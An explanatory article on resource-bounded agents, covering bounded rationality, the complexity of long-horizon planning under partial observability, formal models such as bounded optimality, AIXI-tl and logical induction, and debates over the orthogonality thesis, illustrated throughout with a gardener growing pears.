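# Resource-bounded agents and the feasibility of long-horizon goals

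## Agents, goals and the resources that limit them

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a chess program. A bounded agent has limited computing time, memory, data and energy, and acts in a world larger than itself. Every real agent is bounded, but the classical theory of rational choice describes an agent without these limits. In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the proposal to replace that theory with one that fits real agents. An agent's limits matter most for goals far in the future, because these require the most foresight.

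Suppose a gardener plants a pear tree and wants a good crop in eight years. Each week the gardener, who is the agent in this example, looks at the tree and then waters it, prunes it, sprays it or leaves it alone. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations. The goal is what the agent's choices aim at, here the crop. A utility function makes the goal precise by assigning a number to each possible outcome, such as 10 for a full crop, 4 for a poor one and 0 for a dead tree.

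A goal's horizon is how far ahead the outcomes it depends on are, in steps or in time. The gardener's horizon is eight years, or 416 weekly steps. Many agents also care less about an outcome the later it comes. The usual way to express this is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count for γ^t of its full value. With a factor of 0.9 per year, a crop eight years away counts for about 43 percent as much as the same crop today.

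Discounting is part of an agent's goal and is independent of its ability to plan. A gardener who discounts steeply wants something soon, whereas one who cannot work out how this winter's pruning will affect the tree in year eight may want the distant crop as much as an expert does but be bad at getting it.

### The ideal of maximising expected utility

In standard theory, an agent choosing under uncertainty weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Suppose a full crop has a utility of 10, a poor crop 4 and a dead tree 0. If hard pruning leads to these outcomes with probabilities of 50, 20 and 30 percent, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.8. If light pruning leads to them with probabilities of 30, 60 and 10 percent, its expected utility is 5.4. An agent that maximises expected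 utility therefore prunes hard.

The case for the recipe rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the theorem's three conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never run in a circle. Second, no outcome is infinitely better than another. Third, if the agent prefers one gamble to another, it still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. An agent that meets all three conditions behaves as if it were maximising Σ p_i · u(x_i), the sum over outcomes of probability times utility. The conditions don't restrict what the agent wants or how far away it lies. They also don't specify how the agent finds the best option, which is where its limited resources matter.

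In *The Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) treated a whole policy as a single decision. For example, a cook with a sixth egg that may be rotten chooses among plans such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Taken to its logical end, this means choosing today one policy for the rest of one's life, with every contingency covered. Savage thought this ridiculous as practical advice, and held that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic in this way. Savage therefore limited the theory to "small worlds", problems that someone has trimmed until the options are few enough to survey. Much of the work of deciding lies in this trimming, which happens before the theory applies. Savage had no general rule for it and suspected that it came down to judgement and experience.

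The ideal also assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Savage described a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, that person must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he had no proof.

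Time also limits an agent, because the world keeps changing while it deliberates. *Computational Limits*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives an example in which the agent's best plan so far improves with thought but loses value with every moment of delay. The agent in this example does best to act after about 2.5 units of time, and beyond 4.3 units it would have done better to act on its first guess. A real agent rarely knows these numbers in advance, and working them out also takes time.

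Settling for a good enough policy takes far fewer resources than finding the best one. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) explains the difference in terms of logic. An agent can confirm that a policy is good enough by examining that policy alone, but to confirm that it is the best, the agent has to compare it with every other policy, unless some structure in the problem eliminates many of them at once.

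### How fast a full search grows

Suppose an agent has 10 actions to choose from at every step and wants to compare every possible sequence of them. To look 10 steps ahead, it must check 10^10 sequences, or ten billion, which a computer can easily do. To look 60 steps ahead, it must check 10^60. A machine that checked 10^18 sequences every second would need about 3 × 10^34 years, while the universe is roughly 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Faster hardware hardly helps, because each tenfold increase in speed adds only one step. For the gardener, 60 weekly steps cover a little over a year, which still leaves almost seven years before the crop.

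Those figures count only fixed sequences of actions. There are far more policies that respond to what the agent observes. If the agent can make one of two observations after each action, a 10-step problem has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 points at which it might have to choose an action. With 10 actions available at each point, there are 10^1023 distinct policies.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the same calculation for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such moves gives 10^120 variations. Shannon calculated that a machine taking a microsecond over each variation would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the correct figure is nearer 10^106. But he also estimated that only about 10^43 positions can occur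 on the board, because many different games pass through the same position.

That second count matters because an agent that can see exactly which state the world is in doesn't need to remember how the world got there. It can use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end, calculating the value of each state once and storing it. If the gardener's tree had 1,000 distinguishable states, planning 60 weeks ahead with 10 actions would take about 60 × 10 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 600 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a moment. The figure of 10^60 comes from a much less efficient method.

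Dynamic programming needs a list of states short enough to go through, and chess, with 10^43 positions, has too many. Shannon proposed that a chess program look a few moves ahead and then score the resulting positions with a rough formula, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5 and so on. Programs of this general kind now beat every human player without coming anywhere near a full search. Their search usually stops well before it reaches checkmate, the goal they play for.

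### Planning when part of the world is hidden

In most real settings an agent gets only partial and noisy evidence about the state of the world. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The current observation is no longer enough to decide what to do. A gardener, for example, cannot see a plant's roots, and a yellow leaf may point to one thing after a wet spring and another after a dry one. The whole history can matter, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent can condense its history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state, but a grid of beliefs fine enough to plan with is also exponentially large (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*).

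Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that an agent that sees the full state can compute the best policy in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. When the agent sees the state only partially and the horizon is finite, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. The paper also showed that, even after unlimited computation in advance, such an agent most likely cannot carry out the best policy with a feasible amount of time and memory at each step.

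An agent's problem becomes somewhat easier, though still far from easy, if it looks only for the best policy with a short description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this restriction lowers the problem to a class between NP, which contains well-known hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem, and PSPACE.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that, when the horizon is unlimited, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. The problem is undecidable, so extra computing power cannot solve it. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the intuition: the world has finitely many states, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs about them, and an agent may keep trying plans without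 ever learning whether a solution exists.

How far this result extends to approximate answers depends on discounting. The 1999 paper applied it to approximation in general, but the journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), limits that claim to goals without discounting. The narrower claim is the reliable one. If rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total, so an agent that can tolerate an error of that size can ignore it. At a factor of 0.99, the cut-off comes after 917 steps. The remaining problem is finite, though possibly enormous. An agent that cares equally about all future times has no such cut-off.

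These are all worst-case results. They rule out a method that solves every problem in a class, or solves them all quickly, including problems that arise only in proofs. They don't settle how hard any particular environment is, and the environments agents operate in tend to have structure.

Informative observations are one kind of structure that helps. Dobson and colleagues assume that the agent can guess the hidden state correctly from its current observation with at least some fixed probability, whatever the state is. If that probability is 0.2, the chance that 20 guesses in a row all fail is about 1 percent. The agent does not know which guess was right, but it can track how likely each one is, which compactly summarizes a long history. Near-optimal planning then takes quasipolynomial time, which grows roughly like n^(log n). For n = 1,000 that is about 10^30, compared with 10^301 for 2^n.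 No computer can perform even 10^30 steps in a reasonable time, so the gain is mainly theoretical. Informative observations can also reduce the memory needed to store a policy. In general, writing down an optimal policy can take exponential space, but Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, found near-optimal policies with much shorter descriptions under a similar assumption.

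Undecidable problems can also become decidable when the agent is certain to learn the exact state again and again, for example because the system resets from time to time and the agent can see it happen. The agent's uncertainty then cannot keep growing forever. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) constructed exact algorithms for two classes of such environments. These algorithms determine whether an agent can achieve an unending goal with probability 1, although some goals remain undecidable even in these classes. The wait for full information can be very long. In one of their examples, a system with n + 2 states reveals nothing for 2^n − 1 steps.

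### Three questions about goals

Discussions of bounded agents often conflate three questions: whether an agent can have a given goal at all, whether it can pursue that goal competently over a long horizon, and whether it can keep the goal unchanged for as long as the pursuit takes. The answer can be yes to one and no to another. A gardener may sincerely want pears but kill the tree in its second winter. Another may tend the tree expertly for five years but by then care more about its shade than its pears.

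The complexity results bear directly on an agent's competence. They concern how much computation it takes to find the best policy for an already specified goal, and an agent can want something without knowing the best way to get it. The results also don't settle how competent a limited machine can be, because the best possible policy may be the wrong standard for it. One alternative is bounded optimality, which a program has if it is the best one that a given machine can run in a given environment.

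There are four competing views on what resource limits imply for agents. The first is that limits affect how well an agent pursues a goal but not which goal it can have. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that agents of any intelligence can have any goal. Supporters of the obliqueness thesis argue instead that limits shape the goals themselves, because agents do not divide neatly into goals that are independent of intelligence and beliefs that converge as intelligence increases. A third view is that long tasks will make bounded agents incoherent, so their failures will look more like scattered mistakes than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The fourth view is more optimistic, and holds that an agent can pursue long-horizon goals within its limits by splitting its plans into subgoals and solving one short problem at a time.

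## Formal models of agents with limited computation

A formal model of a bounded agent has to specify what the agent can compute and what counts as doing well within that limit. The main models differ in whether the agent itself, a designer or an outside observer accounts for the resources that thinking uses.

### Satisficing

Simon himself proposed satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. The agent first sets an aspiration level, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. Suppose a gardener is buying a young pear tree at a nursery where quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and each inspection subtracts 0.005 from the result. With an aspiration level of 0.9, the gardener inspects 10 trees on average and buys one with an average quality of 0.95, for a net result of 0.90. A level of 0.99 leads to a better tree but takes an average of 100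 inspections, which lowers the net result to about 0.50. A level of 0.5 takes an average of two inspections and gives a net result of 0.74.

The best level here is 0.9, but the gardener must know both the range of quality and the cost of an inspection to work that out. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that researchers calculated the best aspiration level for certain problems but kept the rest of the agent's design fixed. Satisficing therefore describes many real agents well but doesn't explain how to build a good one.

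Over long horizons, the amount of computation satisficing requires depends on how rare good options are. If one action in ten is acceptable, an agent that tries actions at random needs 10 attempts on average. If it needs a ten-step plan in which every step is acceptable, it needs 10^10 attempts on average. A satisficing agent does not have to compare all plans with each other, but it still has to find one that works. If it can check each step separately, which is not always possible, it needs only about 100 attempts.

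### Metareasoning and its regress

An agent can also use metareasoning, which means choosing which computations to run, and when to stop, by weighing their likely benefits against their drawbacks. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a paper that dates from the 1980s, divides the value of a computation into the benefit of knowing more about the problem, such as which disease a patient has, and the losses caused by the computation itself, such as the harm from delaying treatment. When delay is very harmful, a rough method that finishes quickly can be worth more than an exact one.

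For example, a gardener is considering a treatment for a diseased tree that has an expected utility of 6. An hour of reading has a 30 percent chance of turning up a treatment worth 8, which adds 0.3 × (8 − 6) = 0.6 on average. If the disease does 0.4 worth of damage in that hour, the net value of reading is 0.2.

However, the gardener also has to estimate the 30 percent and the 0.4. If making those estimates takes long enough to reduce the value of the outcome by 0.3, it would have been better to treat the tree at once. Deciding whether to make the estimates also takes time, as does deciding whether to analyse that decision, and so on without end. This is called the regress problem. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best computation is often harder than solving the original problem. In chess, for instance, it would mean finding which positions to examine to reach the best move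 within the time limit.

Practical systems stop the regress with a simple fixed rule, such as a limit on how far a chess program looks ahead. Such rules work well, but they are not guaranteed to be the best available. They matter more as the horizon grows, because an early decision can affect everything after it. Where to plant a tree deserves more thought than how to water it today, but how much more depends on consequences the gardener has not yet worked out.

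### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimising the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. The optimisation happens before the agent starts, so the agent only has to run the resulting program.

Their definition has four ingredients. There is a machine M, the finite set L_M of all programs that M can run, a set E of possible environments with a probability for each, and a utility function that assigns a number to the environment's whole history. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of the history that results when M runs program l. A program is bounded-optimal if it achieves the maximum:

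l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M.

The definition of a perfectly rational agent looks similar, but it takes the maximum over all possible rules for turning observations into actions, including rules that no program on M could carry out in time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would choose perfect moves but lose every tournament game on time. By contrast, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. This number has about 20 million digits but is finite, so at least one of the programs has the best expected results under tournament rules. Some program therefore always meets the standard of bounded optimality, although the definition doesn't help anyone find that program.

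Russell and Subramanian found the best program for a simple agent with limited computing time, a machine that sorts mail. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends it to a bin. A correct bin scores 1, a wrong bin scores 0, and rejecting the letter scores something in between. The machine can run several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on the best answer it has so far.

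If the arrival time of the next letter is known exactly, the machine's best program is the most accurate network that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program is the network with the highest accuracy after that deduction. Running several networks in sequence can help only when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone yields 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one yields 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the best possible result, although the 5-second procedure alone equals it.

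In a simulation with 40 networks, the best sequence scored about 7 percent higher than the best single network on the same hardware at the most productive arrival rate, about six letters a minute. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable, because a quick answer was already available when a letter came early. A form of dynamic programming finds the sequence in time proportional to n²L for n procedures with a total running time of L.

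For more complex agents, strict bounded optimality is probably too hard to achieve, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser version. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine k times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they call a sorting algorithm optimal.

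Under the looser standard, a doubling construction can handle unknown deadlines. The designer takes the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and the agent runs them in that order. If the deadline turns out to be at time T, the first program with a budget of at least T has a budget below 2T, and all the programs up to and including it take less than 4T together. On a machine four times faster, they finish before T, and the agent has an answer at least as good as that of a program whose designer knew the deadline. With the three procedures above, the agent runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the 2-second procedure for both the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and the 7-second procedure for the 8-second deadline. The faster machine completes all of this in 2.75 seconds.

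The doubling construction shows that an agent can make up for not knowing how long it has to think by running on a machine that is faster by a constant factor. It does not show that this is enough for acting over a long horizon, because nothing the sorter does with one letter affects the next. The general definition covers long horizons, because utility depends on the whole history, but Russell and Subramanian give no method for constructing agents that act over them.

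### A price on departing from habit

A different approach, which Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, borrow from physics, measures thinking by how far it changes an agent's behaviour. The agent starts with a default policy p0, which gives the probability of each option if it does not think at all. Deliberation turns this into a new policy p. The agent's choices maximise

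Σ p(x)·U(x) − (1/β)·Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/p0(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the divergence of the new policy from the default, which is zero if they are the same and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price: a high β means that processing information is cheap. Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions: the cost of a change depends only on its probability, less probable changes cost more, and a change made in two stages costs the sum of the stages. The policy that maximises the expression is

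p(x) = p0(x)·exp(β·U(x)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier pruning example, hard pruning had an expected utility of 5.8 and light pruning 5.4. Suppose leaving the tree alone has a utility of 4, and out of habit the gardener leaves it alone 70 percent of the time, prunes lightly 20 percent and prunes hard 10 percent.

| β | Prunes hard | Prunes lightly | Leaves alone | Expected utility |
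|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (habit only) | 10% | 20% | 70% | 4.46 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 22% | 67% | 4.51 |
| 1 | 29% | 38% | 33% | 5.05 |
| 10 | 96% | 4% | under 0.001% | 5.79 |

At a β of 0.1, thinking is penalized so heavily that the gardener hardly departs from habit. At 10, the gardener nearly always picks the best option. At 1, the most likely choice is light pruning, a compromise between the habit and the best option.

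A gardener who had to solve this formula before acting would face the regress again, since the formula is harder to maximise than utility alone. Ortega and Braun's agent instead tries options at random until its resources run out and keeps the best one. It never solves the formula, which is an outside observer's description of the resulting choices. In their example, an agent draws numbers between 1 and 10 from an urn where high numbers are rare, and each draw deducts 0.02 from the result. The expected net result peaks at about 35 draws. More draws have much the same effect on the agent's choices as a higher β.

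For sequences of decisions, Ortega and Braun apply the formula at every decision point, working backwards from the end. Each point can have its own β, so an agent can think harder about some decisions than others. If the agent has unlimited computation and uses the probabilities of its observations without adjusting them, the method reduces to ordinary dynamic programming.

Each departure from the default uses resources, measured in bits, and these add up over the steps, so a long horizon requires good habits. If the gardener's default is to pick one of 10 actions at random each week, always taking the right one uses log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per week, which comes to about 1,380 bits over 416 weeks. If the default already picks the right action 90 percent of the time, the total is only 63 bits. The good default is an example of amortised computation, which is work that an agent does once,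 in learning or preparation, and reuses in many later decisions with little extra computation. The model takes the default as given and does not count the resources needed to acquire it, or to work backwards through every possible history. Ortega and Braun leave the relation between their measure and ordinary computing time and memory to later work.

### AIXI-tl

Other models, meant to be fully general, come from agent foundations, the field that studies what agents are and how they can reason. Its best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to its horizon. No computer can run AIXI, because its calculation never finishes.

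AIXI-tl, described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. The designer sets three limits: a length l in bits for programs, a time t for each program in each cycle of observation and action, and a maximum length for proofs. Before the first cycle, AIXI-tl searches every possible proof up to the maximum length and keeps the programs of at most l bits that it can prove never overestimate their own future reward. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs for time t. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it can achieve, and AIXI-tl takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the programs never overestimate, the highest estimate is a lower bound on the reward its program would achieve.

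The resulting agent is at least as good, by this measure, as any program within the length limit l and the per-cycle time limit t whose choices can be justified by a short enough proof. Each cycle takes computation time of order t·2^l, and the initial setup usually takes far longer. If l is 100 bits, there are about 10^30 programs. Even if each program took only one step, a machine running 10^18 steps per second would need about 40,000 years for one cycle.

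Long horizons raise two further problems for AIXI-tl. The first is that the winning program can change from cycle to cycle, so each new winner has to continue what another began. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* compares this to taking over someone else's chess game midway through. Changing players between games does no harm, but an eight-year project may have no comparable break at which to switch programs.

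The other problem, which also affects AIXI, is choosing the horizon. A fixed lifetime works if the designer knows it. Discounting introduces a time scale that is just as arbitrary. An agent could also look as far ahead as it has lived, as people seem to do, but this too restricts its foresight from the outset.

Without a limit on its planning horizon, an agent can end up never collecting any reward. Suppose an agent earns l days of holiday by working √l days in a row, and only holidays count as reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With an infinite lifetime, one more day of work always earns a longer holiday, so the agent works forever and gets no reward. The paper leaves open whether the choice of horizon is a minor detail or a central problem for planning in general.

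### Logical induction

Planning also requires an agent to have beliefs about calculations it has not finished. Standard probability theory cannot represent such beliefs because it requires certainty about every mathematical fact from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time.

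The logical induction algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 percent. The traders are simple programs that look for mistakes in the prices. If a claim costs 40 cents and its negation 50 cents, a trader that buys both for 90 cents is guaranteed $1 whether or not the claim is true. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

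To meet this condition, the algorithm adds more traders to the market every day. It gives each trader a budget and gives less weight to those later in its list. It then searches for prices at which the traders' combined bets can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such prices always exist because the traders have to adjust their bets smoothly as prices change. The gains on all days add up to less than $1, so no trader can profit without limit.

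Many good properties follow from this one condition. In the limit, the probabilities are consistent with logic. Logical inductors also learn to recognise patterns in what is provable, often long before they could check the individual cases. If no quick method predicts distant decimal digits of π, they learn to give a 10 percent probability to the claim that such a digit is a 7. They also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, which would be useful to an agent that has to postpone part of its planning. Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the paper, has since drawn on logical induction to argue for the obliqueness thesis.

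These guarantees hold only in the limit, or after some unknown amount of time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every provable claim and margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. Such a function could be used to decide whether any given claim is provable, which no algorithm can do. A logical inductor also cannot direct its effort towards the claims that matter for a decision, and it is far too slow for practical use. An agent with a deadline in eight years needs an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and a useful estimate of how much computation a task will take, but according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory provides neither.

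### Bounded inductive agents

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choosing actions. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. For each one, the agent chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each output a recommended option and a predicted reward for choosing it.

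A bounded inductive agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent can ignore it only if the agent keeps testing it by taking the recommended actions, and the total reward from those tests falls further and further short of what was predicted.

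Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. For every decision, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much soon run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's average overestimate shrinks too.

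This agent can handle the bets on distant digits of π that troubled Savage. Suppose one option pays the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. After many such bets, a bounded inductive agent that cannot predict the digits learns to value the first option at 0.5 and takes the 0.6. More generally, if in each round some option can be quickly shown to pay at least a certain amount, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high as the average of those amounts.

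The theory also covers cases where the environment depends on the agent's own reasoning. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it does not. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice in advance and would always prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A bounded inductive agent learns from its rewards that choosing the second option pays nothing, so it settles on the first.

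These agents are much easier to construct than bounded-optimal ones and need only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses they test, but their good behaviour is guaranteed only in the limit. By design, they also learn to maximise the reward of the current decision and ignore its effect on later ones. Such an agent would learn not to prune in winter, because pruning takes effort now and brings benefits only later. Its designer could instead treat the choice of a whole eight-year plan as one decision. But the agent learns by repetition, and a gardener who started at 20 would complete only seven such plans by age 76.

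### What the models leave out

All the models of choice above take the goal as given, and most assume that holding it uses no resources. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the utility function is external to the agent and defines the designer's problem. A bounded-optimal program may contain no description of the goal. On a very small machine, the best program for growing pears might be a calendar that triggers pruning in January and spraying in April. Only the designer has a goal in this case, so it makes little sense to ask whether the program keeps its goal.

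Ortega and Braun's model penalizes an agent for changing its policy, but the agent can look up the utility of any option it considers without using any of its limited resources, and those utilities never change. AIXI-tl and the bounded inductive agents receive their rewards as numbers from outside, so they never have to judge how well they are doing. The gardener has no such signal, and for eight years must remember what the tree is for and judge from its leaves and branches whether it is growing as intended. This uses some of the limited memory and attention the gardener needs for everything else, and errors or new experiences can change the goal during that time.

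Russell and Subramanian come closest to this issue when they discuss agents that learn. If such an agent's program is too small, the program may never reach a stable best form. They suggest the agent would then have to accept a shorter horizon and keep replacing its program as it goes out of date. Their framework can measure how well each new version performs by the designer's utility function, but not whether the agent still has the same goal after rewriting itself.

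## The view that limits affect how well a goal is pursued, not which goal

The formal models above work the same way whatever the goal is, and supporters of the orthogonality thesis think this is roughly true of real agents too. In their view, a shortage of memory or computing time makes an agent worse at growing pears or proving theorems, but it doesn't make the agent want pears more than theorems.

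### Two forms of the orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final ...". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For example, a highly intelligent agent might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating digits of π forever.

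Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not those ends are reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

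Bostrom allows some exceptions, and two of them come from limited resources. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. It may also lack the processing power to use the goal when it makes decisions, and an agent that can't do this hardly has the goal at all. Bostrom adds that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible and still be very hard to build.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divides the thesis into two forms. Under the weak form, for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it, however intelligent the agent has to be. Under the strong form, this agent doesn't have to be complicated, inefficient or confused about itself, and any difficulty it has in pursuing the goal comes from the goal itself.

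The strong form matters more for bounded agents. Suppose an agent that wants to count sand needs a thousand times as much computing power to be as competent as one that wants to survive. The weak form could still be true, but on any given machine the sand counter would be far less capable, so limits would strongly affect which goals capable agents have.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses the labels "strong" and "weak" differently. In that paper, the strong form means that intelligence and goals combine freely in every environment, and the weak form means that they do so in at least one. Yudkowsky's senses apply below.

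### Tractable, intractable and impossible goals

Yudkowsky summarizes the thesis as "goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals". Making paperclips is a tractable goal. An agent has to estimate how many paperclips a policy would produce and find a policy that produces many. Factory managers solve problems of this kind every day.

Yudkowsky's example of an intractable goal is to make the SHA512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a function that turns any data into a string of 512 bits, called a hash, and the slightest change in the data scrambles the hash completely. At any moment, the chance that the hash is zero is about 1 in 10^154, and no agent could work out which actions would improve that chance. To try, it would need a complete record of the universe, including itself. Another goal, making the number of apples on a table both even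 and odd, is contradictory, so no amount of computation helps.

An agent can still want something impossible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. It would soon realise that it had to find a contradiction in classical logic, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. The tractability clause is therefore about competence. Every agent would be hopeless at the hash goal, so an agent that wanted it and failed would not count against the thesis.

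Because of this clause, the thesis is compatible with severe limits on how far ahead agents can plan. If no agent of a given size can plan well over 416 weeks, the gardener who wants pears in eight years will do as badly as anyone else would. The thesis does rule out tighter limits for an agent that wants the distant outcome for its own sake than for one that has some other reason to bring it about.

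### The argument from payment

In Yudkowsky's main argument, aliens offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. They would build factories and look for ore, and they would still feed themselves. So the calculations are feasible, and an agent could run the same ones without wanting the payment.

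Suppose a landowner promises a gardener a large sum for a full crop of pears in eight years. The gardener has to predict how each year's pruning will affect the crop and then find a good schedule. A second gardener, with the same knowledge and abilities, wants the pears for their own sake. Everything the hired gardener works out about the tree is just as useful to the second, who doesn't have to think about how pears lead to money. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a slightly weaker claim, that pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it as a means.

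Yudkowsky also lists an older argument, that the space of possible minds is so large it must contain minds with almost any goal. But the same reasoning would suggest that some very capable minds believe 2 + 2 = 5, and Yudkowsky accepts that the argument supports only a very weak version of the thesis. The payment argument avoids this problem because wanting paperclips doesn't make an agent's predictions less accurate, as a false belief about arithmetic would.

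One objection is that an agent that loves knowledge will learn more than one that cares only about paperclips, and so become more capable. Yudkowsky replies that if an observer can see that research would lead to more paperclips, an equally intelligent paperclip maker can see it too, and will do the research.

A similar objection is that agents that want resources for their own sake will be better at getting them than agents that want them for something else. *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, answers that any long plan is already a chain of subgoals. To make paperclips on a vast scale, an agent must control matter, which requires exploring space, building probes, gathering materials, laying rails and eventually moving a particular lever. Each step has to avoid ruining the later steps it serves. Most of the work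 goes into problems such as designing the probe, and one more goal at the top of the chain adds little. Even if checking that the steps served this goal took 5 percent more computation, the agent would accept that, because helpers that hoarded resources and never gave them back would be useless to it.

Even a 5 percent overhead violates the strong form, which allows none. In the comments on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an earlier posting of Yudkowsky's text, Yudkowsky asks whether the thesis would count as true if a paperclip maker could be 95 percent as efficient as any other agent with the same resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which the gap shrinks to nothing as agents become more sophisticated. Christiano agrees that a 5 percent gap would matter little in practice. In a toy model where two projects compete and luck typically changes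 productivity by a factor of two, the gap lowers a project's chance of winning from 50 to about 48 percent. Christiano worries more that people can easily persuade themselves that one approach is 10 percent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 percent.

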